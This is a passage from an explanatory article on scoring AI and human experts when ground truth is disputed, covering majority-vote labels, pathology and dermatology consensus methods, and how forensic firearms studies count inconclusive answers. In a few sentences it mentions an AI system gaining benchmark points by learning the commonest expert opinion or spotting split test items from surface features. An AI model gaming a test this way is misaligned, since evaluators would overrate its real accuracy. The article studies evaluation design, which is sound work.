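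| How the makers score | AI system | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 70 settled files only | 90% | 100% |
| All 100, with the split files unknown | 63% to 93% | 70% to 100% |
| All 100, with majority answers as correct | 93% | 88% expected |
| Agreement with the majority on the 30 split files | 100% | 60% expected |

The system leads by five points under majority labels, although it made seven mistakes on the settled files and the expert made none. Its lead comes from files where an answer is marked correct only because it agrees with the six. A system could gain these points by learning which opinion is more common among experts, without understanding the files any better.

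If every majority is right, the system's true accuracy is also 93%, and its lead over this expert is as large as any set of true answers would allow. But if the expert differs from the majority only on 12 split files, and the minority is right on all of them, the expert finishes 19 points ahead. Scoring against majority labels therefore gives the system its most favourable result in a range from a five-point lead to a 19-point deficit.

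### When experts score little better than chance

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, give a general model for calculating figures like the expert's 88%. They assume that if a share *p* of experts gives the majority answer to an item, another expert will also give it with probability *p*. That expert's expected accuracy on such items is therefore *p*. For a mixed set, it is the average of *p* weighted by the number of items at each level of agreement. In the invented test, that is (70 × 1.0 + 30 × 0.6) / 100, or 88%. The standard error for one level of agreement is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of items at that level.

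On 100 items with 60% agreement, an expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50% but only about one chance in 60,000 of reaching 80%. With 90% agreement, the chance of reaching 80% is 99%. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of items more than the expert's ability.

Answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss averages 50% at every level of agreement. By this model, the expert's average score is 50 points higher than the coin's on unanimous items, ten points higher on items split six to four, and the same on items split evenly. On the 30 split files, the expert matches the majority 18 times on average and the coin 15 times, and the coin would score at least as high as the expert about a quarter of the time.

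Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had independently judged each of 500 test images for findings such as an enlarged heart, and the majority judgment became the label. The researchers compared these labels with the answers of three other radiologists and four AI models, all since superseded. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy when all five had agreed on the label, and 63% when the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

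The contested images also hid a large weakness in the models. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, the radiologists were 98% accurate on the unanimous images, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were both 72% accurate. On the 50 images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists were 67% accurate and the two models 62% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 5 and 7 points, or two to four images. Contested images could also put models in the wrong order. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on them but was worse on the unanimous ones.

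One of the paper's main examples, enlarged hearts, is less secure. The radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly equal F1 scores overall, at 0.68 and 0.66. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are right.) On the unanimous images, the scores were 0.70 and 0.35, but only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the gap depends on a few patients. The gap in accuracy was seven points on unanimous images, the same as on images with a four-to-one vote.

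The paper's results for language tasks also suggest that a large enough set of contested items can separate strong systems from weak ones. Four models had to choose one of three answers describing what one sentence implied about another. They scored between 50% and 61% on 1,599 pairs with three-to-two votes, and between 69% and 89% on 5,759 unanimous pairs. The differences between models were smaller on the contested pairs, but the models ranked in the same order. All four also scored far above the 33% expected from random answers.

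The model describes an expert who votes like a randomly chosen colleague. Elangovan and colleagues extend it to machines when they expect 60% accuracy at 60% agreement "regardless of whether humans or machines are classifying data". A system that has learned the most common opinion can do much better, as the invented system did by matching all 30 majorities, and an expert who notices what the majority missed will do worse. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the majority label as the truth and leave other ways of deriving it to later work.

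Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement when even experts score poorly, and giving the number of items, the number of opinions per item and the share of positive cases with each result. They also treat an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way. The makers of the invented test would report that the system was 90% accurate on 70 settled files and agreed with the majority on all 30 files split six to four, so readers could see that the second figure does not measure accuracy.

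### Other ways to form a consensus

A majority vote is one way to combine opinions, and the choice of method can change the results. The Gleason 2019 challenge was a competition in which algorithms graded prostate cancer in small tissue samples. Pathologists outline the glands in a sample and grade them from 1 to 5, then add the grades of the two most widespread patterns to get the sample's score. Three to six pathologists, from a group of six, marked each sample. The organisers merged their drawings with STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates the consensus and each expert's reliability at the same time.

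In *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology*, Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker repeated the merging with a simple majority vote and with a vote that gave more weight to experts who agreed with their colleagues. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The three versions of the consensus agreed strongly with one another, at 0.85 to 0.93, but the ranking of experts by their agreement with the consensus changed with the version used. One pathologist ranked fourth with the STAPLE consensus and third with the weighted vote.

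Leaving each expert's own drawings out of the consensus made a larger difference. The agreement score of the pathologist who had agreed best with the STAPLE consensus fell from 0.71 to 0.58, below a colleague's 0.65. Experts who help create the reference answers therefore have an advantage over an AI system that did not, and a fair comparison has to remove that advantage.

Small changes to the scoring rule also affected the results. Foucart and colleagues tried counting a sample's second grade only if it covered at least half the area of the first. This raised one pathologist's average agreement with the others from 0.38 to 0.52 on the same drawings. On one sample, four experts' drawings gave scores of 6, 6, 8 and 2 under this rule, while two consensus methods both gave 4, which none of the experts' drawings had given. One of the four experts had not closed some outlines properly, a fault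 in about 15% of all the drawings.

Foucart and colleagues had only the public training samples, so they could not recalculate the competition's results. They showed that the method changes how human experts rank against the key, and inferred that it could also change how algorithms rank. Some experts had marked few samples, which makes their ranks less certain.

### Scoring against many plausible answers

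In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2023, revised 2025), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues avoid choosing one consensus. They worked with photographs of skin conditions and 419 possible diagnoses. Each dermatologist had ranked the conditions that seemed possible, with ties allowed. The table shows what six dermatologists wrote for one case.

| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
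|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanocytic naevus, melanoma and ecchymoses (tied) | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

The standard method gives a dermatologist's first choice 1 point, second choice 1/2 and third choice 1/3, and divides the points equally among tied conditions. Haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, gets 2.83 of the 8.67 points, or 33%. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 27%. The method then records haemangioma as the only correct answer, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma as a possibility.

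Stutz and colleagues treat such percentages as uncertain estimates. Their simpler method generates many alternative sets of percentages, called plausibilities, that the same rankings could reasonably support. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 100%. A "reliability" setting controls how far the alternatives can differ from the original figures. Raising it has much the same effect as adding annotators, and setting it to infinity gives the same result as the standard method.

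A second method, based on the Plackett–Luce model of rankings, more closely matches how a doctor makes a list. It assumes that a dermatologist picks the first condition with a probability equal to its plausibility, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. From the lists, the method infers the plausibilities that could have produced them.

The researchers drew 1,000 sets of plausibilities for each case and noted the most plausible condition in each set. A case's "annotation certainty" is the largest share of its sets in which the same condition came first. To score an AI model that offers three diagnoses, they calculate the share of sets, across all cases, whose most plausible condition is among the three. This is an uncertainty-adjusted version of ordinary accuracy.

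In the example, one model listed atypical naevus, haemangioma and melanocytic naevus. Standard scoring gives it full credit because haemangioma is on the list. Its adjusted score is 0.70 by the Plackett–Luce method and 0.52 by the simpler one, mainly because it left out melanoma. A second model listed haemangioma, melanocytic naevus and melanoma, and its adjusted scores by the same two methods are 1.00 and 0.99. Standard scoring gives both models full credit, although the omission would matter greatly to a patient with melanoma.

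At least a quarter of the cases in the test set had annotation certainty well below 1. Stutz and colleagues report that standard evaluation could overstate performance by "several percentage points". Even at one fixed reliability setting, accuracy differed by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. They also tested a stricter measure, "set accuracy", which requires the model's top two or three diagnoses to match the draw's top two or three exactly. Scores were much lower on this measure, and the ranking of the four models changed.

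The researchers had only the dermatologists' opinions to score against, so they measured the overstatement relative to their own model of uncertainty. They had also trained the four AI models on the percentages from the standard method, so some drop was likely once the scoring allowed other answers. The size of the drop depends on the reliability setting, which has no obviously correct value, and they advise testing a range. The study is therefore good evidence that a single score hides a lot of variation, but weaker evidence about how often the models' diagnoses were wrong.

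More annotators might not have removed the uncertainty. The researchers discussed particularly uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed the disagreements mostly to missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a few to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that another examination would have been more useful than another opinion for many of these patients.

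### Whether the split files earn their cost

Test makers have good reasons to leave unresolved cases out, the first being that such cases reveal little about accuracy for the money. The makers would need about 200 files split six to four to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an expert who sides with the majority 60% of the time from a coin flip, at the usual level of statistical significance. With ten experts per file, that means 2,000 judgments before any discussion begins. Far fewer files are needed when the panel is unanimous, because a coin would match the panel on eight files in a row only once in 256 attempts. A maker with a fixed budget who wants to know which of two systems is more accurate should spend most of that budget on cases that experts can settle.

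Disputed items may also be faulty. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, checked six collections of skin images and found irrelevant images, near-duplicates and wrong labels that earlier checks had missed. They removed the irrelevant images and near-duplicates after several dermatologists had confirmed them. Keeping every disputed item would also keep any that have faults like these. This is a reason to check disputed items for faults first, but not to drop items that experts still disagree about after the check.

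Hedging is harder to deal with. If the makers give a point for answering "unresolved" on each split file, a system could earn all 30 points by giving that answer every time. If they accept either yes or no on those files, every system earns the 30 points, so the files don't help compare systems. Mixing the split files with the settled ones, without showing the system which is which, makes always answering "unresolved" less rewarding. A system that called all 100 files unresolved would then score 30, while one that got 63 settled files right and never used the option would score 63. Systems could still gain points by learning to recognize split files from features such as length or topic, without being able to assess the evidence in them.

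These objections are strongest when the makers want a single accuracy figure, and weaker when they use the split files to measure something else, such as confidence. Suppose a system reports 97% confidence on the split files as often as on the settled ones. Either it has missed a difficulty that the experts noticed, or it is using information that they lack. The makers can have the system generate its reasons and look for evidence that the experts overlooked. A system more capable than the panel might be justified in its high confidence, so low confidence is not automatically a merit.

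Stutz and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), studied conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. They set the size of these sets using skin cases with one voted label each, and aimed to include the right answer 72% of the time. Measured against the individual experts' annotations, the sets fell short of that target by 10% on average. The sets were too small because the voted labels hid how widely the experts' opinions varied, and an evaluator who had kept only the votes could not have found the problem. The annotations are still opinions, so the shortfall shows that the sets left out views that experts held, but it doesn't show how often they left out the true condition.

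Split files can also test reasoning, because a case with no agreed verdict usually contains smaller questions that do have answers. In the file about the nurse's delay, the makers can check whether the system reports the times in the notes correctly, notices that the blood pressure chart is missing, applies a 15-minute rule correctly when asked to, and reaches the same conclusion after they reword the question. They can do this without anyone deciding whether the delay was acceptable. But the makers have to write the questions, and experts have to agree on the answers. Agreement is easier to reach on times and missing documents than on general qualities such as "sound reasoning", as the poor agreement among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study suggests.

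## What did forensic science learn from the dispute over inconclusive findings?

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count "I can't tell" answers when they measure how often examiners make mistakes. Unlike the makers of the invented test set, they know the right answer to every item, because they fired the guns or took the fingerprints themselves. Yet the error rate for one set of answers can still be 0.7%, 2% or 66%, depending on the counting rule. The rate matters in court because the US Supreme Court told judges in 1993 that they should ordinarily consider a technique's known or potential error rate before admitting scientific evidence.

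### How a black-box study works

When a gun fires, its barrel scratches the bullet, and its firing pin and other parts mark the cartridge case, the metal shell that holds the powder. An examiner looks at two bullets or two cases side by side under a microscope to judge whether the same gun marked both. The examiner first compares class characteristics, such as calibre, which every gun of a given model shares. If these match, the examiner compares individual characteristics, the tiny marks left by one gun's imperfections and wear.

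A black-box study tests these judgments without looking at how examiners reach them. Researchers fire guns, record which gun each item came from, and arrange the items in pairs, some from the same gun (same-source pairs) and some from two different guns (different-source pairs). Examiners then judge each pair as an "identification" (same gun), an "exclusion" (different guns, which firearms examiners usually call "elimination") or "inconclusive", and the researchers compare these answers with their records. Fingerprint studies follow the same steps with prints from known fingers.

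Early firearms studies were too easy because every questioned bullet had a match in the packet, so an examiner could succeed by choosing the closest one. In *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, Dorfman and Valliant (2022) describe a small unpublished study from 2012 that was probably the first to include bullets without a match. Examiners wrongly declared matches in 21 of the different-source pairs and correctly excluded only 32. Many seem to have assumed that every bullet had a match, as in earlier tests.

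Newer studies present separate pairs, some with no match. The FBI ran one of the largest with the Ames Laboratory, and Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) reported it in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. The 173 volunteer examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The researchers estimated that examiners wrongly attributed 0.66% of different-source bullet pairs and 0.93% of different-source cartridge-case pairs to the same source.

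The researchers know from their records whether two bullets came from the same gun, but they do not know whether anyone could tell this from the bullets. Some barrels leave few usable marks, and a bullet can lose its marks when it hits a wall. Whether a pair is decidable depends on the marks that survive and on the examiner's skill and equipment. A better microscope could therefore make an undecidable pair decidable without changing whether the bullets came from the same gun.

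### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose examiners judge 1,000 different-source pairs. They wrongly identify 10 as same-source, correctly exclude 640 and call 350 inconclusive. The error rate depends on how the researchers treat the 350 inconclusive results.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 10 / 650 | 1.5% |
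| Count them as errors | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |

The 1% is the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly linked to the same gun. The 1.5% is the share of definite answers that were wrong. The 36% is the share of pairs for which examiners did not reach the correct answer, for whatever reason.

The range is wider in the FBI and Ames data. Dorfman and Valliant's breakdown covers 2,842 judgments of different-source bullets: 20 identifications, 961 exclusions and 1,861 inconclusives. The three rules give error rates of 0.70%, 2.04% and 66.19%. For same-source bullets, where the error is a false exclusion, they give 2.92%, 3.67% and 23.42%.

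Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, asked who is responsible for each kind of error. The rules of AFTE, the firearms examiners' professional association, permit an inconclusive finding, so an examiner who reports one has done nothing wrong, and the first rule measures examiner error. The third measures what they call process error, as when a gun leaves poor marks and the court gets no answer, though the examiner is not to blame. In a 2020 summary with the same title, CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work, recommends calculating the two rates separately and rejects leaving inconclusives out. Hofmann and colleagues also proposed a fourth rule, which counts an inconclusive as an exclusion because in both cases the examiner has failed to link the items. Under this rule, an inconclusive is an error only when the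 items came from the same source.

The rule for counting inconclusive answers matters less when they are rare. In one study, handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed the samples to one person in 114 of them (3.1%). Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that the researchers had in effect counted inconclusives as correct by leaving them in the total. Removing them raised the rate only to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers and had also reported the rate Kukucka preferred.

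An article in Scientific American defends firearms identification by arguing that false positives are below 1% in recent studies and would be rarer still if a second examiner checked the result, as is usual in casework. This supports the claim that examiners seldom declare a false match in tests, but it does not show that they can usually tell when bullets came from different guns. In the FBI and Ames study, examiners correctly excluded only 34% of the different-source bullets.

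### Can "inconclusive" be the wrong answer?

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that an inconclusive answer is an error when the marks on a pair of bullets are clear enough for a competent examiner to decide, and correct when the marks are poor. By the same reasoning, an examiner who declares an identification from marks that cannot support one has made an error even if both bullets came from the same gun. To determine which pairs are inconclusive, they proposed either having independent experts assess the pairs before the study or using the majority answer of the examiners who took part.

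Their proposal addresses a weakness in the usual error rate, which lets an examiner avoid mistakes by declining every difficult pair. But it adds a second answer key, for whether each pair can be decided, and that key comes from opinion. If a panel judges a pair of bullets inconclusive, and one examiner notices a difference and correctly says that they came from different guns, the proposal counts that correct answer as an error. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, and add that a panel might confidently agree on the wrong source, or change its mind if asked again. Majority labels in the invented test set had the same fault.

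Dorfman and Valliant would replace the panel with measurements. Researchers would scan many bullets from one class of guns, give every pair a closeness score, and work out how common each score is among same-source pairs and among different-source pairs. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. In an invented example, a score of 0.8 is about 4,000 times as common among same-source pairs, a score of 0.275 is about 3,000 times as common among different-source pairs, and a score of 0.535 is equally common in both. If evidence counts as weak when a score is less than 8 times as common in one group as in the other, scores from 0.46 to 0.61 are inconclusive. An examiner who calls a pair that scores 0.30 inconclusive has missed usable evidence.

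In one study of a single kind of mark from a single gun model, an algorithm reached a conclusion on every pair and was wrong on 1.25% of them. Examiners who judged some of the same pairs called 28.2% inconclusive. Dror and Scurich's standard would count all of those as errors, giving the examiners an error rate of 31.8%. Dorfman and Valliant hesitate to generalise from such a narrow study. People also chose the cut-off of 8 and the measure of closeness, so the algorithm consistently applies a boundary that people set. Whether a pair is decidable therefore depends on the method used to judge it.

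Inconclusive answers can also make an error rate unreliable without being errors themselves. Dorfman and Valliant compare them to blank answers in a survey, which bias the results if people skip a question for reasons related to what it measures. The FBI and Ames study was also missing answers because examiners dropped out. Of the 256 who received a first packet, 32% returned no results, and another 32% quit before finishing all six packets. When examiners compared the same bullets from different guns twice, they chose the same category only 64.7% of the time, so an examiner who is undecided in a test might make an identification in a real case.

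For this reason, they treat inconclusive answers as potential errors, which puts the false-positive rate for bullets in that study anywhere between 0.7% and 66%. The upper limit is very pessimistic, because it assumes that all 1,861 inconclusive answers would have become false identifications. The examiners also recorded which way they leaned, and only 268 of the inconclusive answers leaned towards identification. If only those had become identifications, the rate would have been about 10%, which is still 14 times the rate under the usual rule.

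### Following the method, and telling pairs apart

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the dispute to a confusion between two questions. The first, method conformance, is whether the examiner followed the method. The second, method performance, is how well the method distinguishes same-source from different-source pairs.

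Suppose a laboratory's rules require a certain number of matching features for an identification. An examiner who declares an identification with fewer features has acted inappropriately, even if the two items came from the same gun. Another examiner may find enough features and follow every rule but still be wrong, which makes the identification appropriate but incorrect. An examiner who reports an inconclusive finding makes no claim about the source, so the finding cannot be correct or incorrect, but it can be inappropriate if the pair met the laboratory's requirements for a definite answer.

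This division keeps most of what Dror and Scurich wanted. A supervisor can still object when an examiner avoids deciding a clear case, and nobody has to treat "inconclusive" as a third possibility for where a bullet came from. But the division depends on written criteria. Under AFTE's rules, an identification requires "sufficient" agreement between individual marks, which leaves much of the decision to the examiner. Swofford and colleagues conclude that a laboratory without detailed procedures is unlikely to be able to show that its findings come from a reliable method.

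To measure performance, they recommend publishing every outcome for both kinds of pair. Two of their invented methods show why.

| Method and type of pair | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| First method, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Second method, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Second method, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

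Both methods produce 1% false identifications and 1% false exclusions. But the first method is four times as likely to give an inconclusive finding for a different-source pair as for a same-source pair, and the second method has the opposite pattern. A juror who knew only the error rates could not tell whether an inconclusive finding favored same source or different source. A useless method can also have an error rate of zero, since an examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time makes no false identifications or exclusions.

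Examiners can move between these extremes without getting better at the task. *How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) explains that the inconclusive option gives an examiner two thresholds, one for identification and one for exclusion. When the thresholds are further apart, more of the uncertain pairs fall between them and are called inconclusive, so the definite answers become more accurate.

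Swofford and colleagues want a second table showing how often different examiners reach the same conclusion about the same pair. Laboratories could in principle compile it from real cases, because it does not require anyone to know the source. But it cannot replace the first table, because examiners who agree may all be wrong.

### Inconclusive answers as evidence

If inconclusive answers are more common for one kind of pair, they are evidence about the source. Guyll and colleagues tested this with 228 examiners from crime laboratories across the United States, who made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. The guns had been in general circulation and were of two models, a Beretta and a HiPoint. The Beretta typically leaves fewer marks, so its cartridge cases are harder to compare.

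| Gun and type of pair | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beretta, same source | 397 | 56 | 1 |
| Beretta, different source | 1 | 178 | 272 |
| HiPoint, same source | 454 | 3 | 0 |
| HiPoint, different source | 4 | 145 | 300 |

The examiners made only six errors in 1,429 definite answers. They were inconclusive on 6.5% of same-source pairs and 35.9% of different-source pairs. They recognised 99.1% of the different-source pairs if inconclusive answers are excluded, but only 63.5% if they are included.

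The likelihood ratio of an answer is the share of same-source pairs that receive it, divided by the share of different-source pairs that receive it:

LR = P(answer | same source) / P(answer | different source)

For an inconclusive answer in this experiment, the ratio is 6.5 / 35.9, or about 0.18. A juror multiplies the pre-examination odds of a common source by this ratio to get the updated odds. If other evidence had made the juror 90% sure that the suspect's gun fired a cartridge case found at the scene (odds of 9 to 1), an inconclusive finding would lower the odds to about 1.6 to 1, or 62%.

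The strength of this evidence varies with the gun. If same-source and different-source pairs were equally common, 76.2% of the inconclusive findings for Berettas would come from different-source pairs, against 98.0% for HiPoints. The HiPoint figure depends on only three inconclusive findings for same-source pairs, and three more would have lowered it to 96%. It is more certain that inconclusive findings are more common for different-source pairs, which matters because prosecutors sometimes present these findings as evidence of guilt. Guyll and colleagues recommend that prosecutors disclose them to the defence.

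These ratios may depend on laboratory rules as well as on what examiners can see. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not let examiners exclude a gun on individual marks alone unless they have a gun of the same make and model to examine. Under such a rule, an examiner may have to answer "inconclusive" even when the marks look clearly different. In Guyll and colleagues' experiment, some examiners often answered "inconclusive" on different-source pairs and others almost never did, so an average ratio may describe neither group.

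Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, compared the bullet data from the FBI and Ames study with a 2011 study of fingerprints. They counted items that examiners called unsuitable as inconclusive. Examiners gave inconclusive answers to same-source bullet pairs about a third as often as to different-source pairs. With fingerprints the pattern reversed, and they gave inconclusive answers 2.2 times as often to same-source pairs. The studies' designers had chosen the items differently, so the reversal may reflect the two collections more than the two professions. Either way, researchers can't apply a ratio from one field to another.

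In *Commentary on* (2025), a letter about two proposals for turning examiners' answers into likelihood ratios, Morrison explains why even a ratio from the same field may mislead a court. The examiner in the case may be much better or worse than the average participant, and the evidence may be in better or worse condition than the test items. Morrison suggests starting with results from many examiners and updating them as the individual examiner completes hidden tests under similar conditions.

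In *'Inconclusives'*, Biedermann (2026) proposes giving up the three conclusions. A likelihood ratio for the word "identification" describes how informative the examiner's statement is, but it doesn't distinguish a clear print with 20 distinctive features from a smear with eight, even though the clear print is stronger evidence. Biedermann wants examiners to report the strength of the marks on a continuous scale and let others decide the source. Nobody would then have to decide how to count inconclusive findings. But laboratories would still need data on how often such marks occur, and as Dorfman and Valliant point out, collecting this for the many kinds of gun in use is an enormous task.

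### Separating the examiner from the item

Luby and Kadane asked how much of the variation in inconclusive answers comes from examiners and how much from items. They began with two hypothetical studies in which eight examiners each judge four items, and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In the first, two examiners call every item inconclusive and the other six call none inconclusive, so the variation comes from the examiners. In the second, all eight examiners call the same one item inconclusive, so the variation comes from the items.

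To apply this to real data, they calculated the percentage of inconclusive answers for each examiner and for each item. If V_E is the variance of the examiners' percentages and V_I the variance of the items' percentages, the share they attribute to examiners is

r = V_E / (V_E + V_I)

It equals 1 in the first invented study and 0 in the second. Different examiners saw different items, and some judged as few as three same-source bullet pairs, so the researchers also fitted a logistic model. The model gives each examiner and each item a separate tendency to produce a definite answer, which the researchers used to estimate what would have happened if every examiner had seen every item.

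| Study and type of pair | Share attributed to examiners, from percentages | Share attributed to examiners, from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Fingerprints, different source | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| Bullets, same source* | 53% | 37% |
| Bullets, different source* | 74% | 87% |
| Bullets, different source, other examiners | 25% | 99.5% |

*Examiners who excluded at least one pair on individual marks. The "other examiners" never did.

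They then counted this share of the inconclusive answers as failures. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs, a share of 20% would make 70 of the 350 inconclusive answers failures and bring the failure rate to 8%. With the model's shares, the failure rate for different-source fingerprints rises from 0.1% to 4.2%. For different-source bullets, it rises from 0.8% to 51% among examiners who sometimes excluded on individual marks.

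The last row of the table shows a weakness in the method. Examiners who never excluded on individual marks were inconclusive on nearly every different-source pair, so there was little variation in their answers to divide between examiner and item. One calculation attributed a quarter of the inconclusives to the examiners, and the other attributed nearly all of them. More generally, if every examiner were too cautious to the same degree, the percentages would not differ between examiners, and the method would attribute the inconclusives to the items. The choice of items also affects the result. The fingerprint study included both very clear and very poor prints, which increased the variance between items and made the examiners' share look smaller.

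Biedermann welcomed the approach but objected to calling an item inconclusive. An item can be harder or easier to decide, but "inconclusive" is an examiner's report, and its probability depends on the true source, the item's difficulty and the examiner's willingness to commit. Biedermann also asked how a share of inconclusive answers can count against examiners if no single inconclusive answer is an error. Luby and Kadane partly anticipate this by calling their result a "failure rate" rather than an error rate. The shares are more useful for diagnosis, because they help a laboratory decide whether to look first at its examiners' thresholds or at the quality of its evidence.

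### When examiners do not know that it is a test

The participants in all of these studies knew that researchers were testing them and had reason to protect their profession's reputation. Examiners surveyed by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) reported that about 20% of their casework conclusions were inconclusive. In the FBI and Ames study, the figure was well over 40%, as *A call for open science in forensics* (2024) points out. The difference may arise because examiners are more cautious in a test, but the test items may also have been harder, and examiners may misremember their own casework.

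The Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent public laboratory, has hidden tests in its firearms examiners' ordinary work since December 2015. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Staff from a separate quality division fire guns from several sources, including some that the police had marked for destruction. They package the bullets and cartridge cases like police evidence and submit them as a normal request. If they use more than one gun, they mark the items with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, so that they can check afterwards which gun fired each item.

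By June 2021, 11 examiners had completed 51 of these mock cases. They made no false identifications in 143 different-source comparisons and no false exclusions in 386 same-source comparisons. They called 74% of the different-source comparisons and 31% of the same-source comparisons inconclusive. Among the same-source comparisons, they called 57% of those involving bullets inconclusive, but only 5% of those involving cartridge cases.

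The absence of errors is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Even if the comparisons were independent, a laboratory with a false-identification rate of 2% would make no errors in 143 pairs about one time in 18. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure, not an individual's accuracy. The laboratory counted inconclusive answers as satisfactory if they were technically sound, and every comparison passed. Neuman and colleagues had to leave out 12 bullet comparisons because staff had not marked the items or the ink had rubbed off. Somebody knew the source of those bullets when they were fired, but without the markings, the section manager could not determine it by re-examining them.

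The Houston examiners knew that any case might be a test. An examiner who identified a test won a gift card, and one who wrongly suspected a real case owed the director a dollar. Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, used these guesses in a 2025 paper to compare tests that examiners had recognised with tests they had not. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that three of the 11 examiners had recognised tests, and that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised a test. Scurich called this direct proof that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. Dror wrote in a letter to the journal that the finding refuted the whole approach researchers had taken to black-box studies.

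Others dispute the result. Guyll told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions, but did not discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said the paper had left out important context from testimony it quoted, and that comparing national studies with tests in one laboratory was "comparing apples to oranges". The journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns. Scurich replied that the criticisms had little substance. Stout thought something did seem to change when examiners knew about a test, but warned that such a small group might not represent the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country.

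The comparison is also limited because nobody chose at random which tests the examiners would recognise. One examiner noticed that a supposedly new gun smelled too old. The three who spotted tests may also have been more cautious, or the tests they spotted may have been harder. The laboratory did have trouble making bullets look as though they had passed through a person and hit a wall, but a suspiciously clean bullet should be easier to compare, which would make the observed difference smaller. A laboratory could settle the matter by telling randomly chosen examiners that a case is a test and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who receive the same items without being told.

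If Scurich and colleagues are right, examiners take some risks in casework that they avoid in open tests, so an error rate from an open test may be too low. The size of the gap depends on how accurate examiners are when they give definite answers in casework that they would not give in a test. The result would not show that examiners make more false identifications in ordinary work, and the Houston examiners' definite answers contained no errors.

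### What carries over to AI evaluation

The makers of the invented test set can adopt Swofford and colleagues' full table with little change. An AI system that gets 63 of 70 settled files right has an accuracy of 90%, whether it answers the other seven wrongly or says that it cannot tell. A hospital might much prefer the system that says it cannot tell, because a doctor would know which files still needed attention. The makers should therefore report right, wrong and inconclusive answers separately.

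The makers can also tell more easily than Luby and Kadane could whether an inconclusive answer is due to the expert or the file, because all ten experts judged all 100 files. If the experts are allowed to answer "can't tell" and two of them give most of those answers, the makers should ask those two what they need to see before giving a definite answer. If all ten give that answer on the same few files, the makers should check whether documents are missing. An AI system that also declines to judge those files has probably detected a real gap, but one that declines files all ten experts found easy may just require more evidence than they did.

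Hidden test cases are useful too. The makers could take a closed file in which a late laboratory result established the cause of an illness, remove that result, and mix the file in with the others. They would know the right answer, as firearms researchers do, but the experts and the system would see only the remaining evidence. A second version with the result restored would show whether the experts and the system become more willing to answer when the evidence improves. The makers would need to disguise the change well and keep more durable records than ink marks, which can rub off.

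The main difference is that firearms researchers know the true answer because they choose which gun to fire. Nobody arranged the events in the 30 split files, and some of those files, such as the one about the nurse's delay, may depend on a disputed standard instead of a hidden fact. The makers therefore cannot sort the split files into the equivalent of same-source and different-source pairs, or calculate a false-positive rate or a likelihood ratio for them. Planted files help only with the difficulties they reproduce. A file with a missing laboratory result can show how a system handles missing evidence, but it shows little about how the system handles a dispute over what nurses owe their patients.

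## Can the answer key be a distribution of expert opinion?

The answer key for each of the 30 split files in the invented test set could be the label distribution, 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, which an AI system would have to predict. The system would then score well for describing expert opinion accurately, which may not be the same as judging the file correctly.

### Learning a distribution instead of one label

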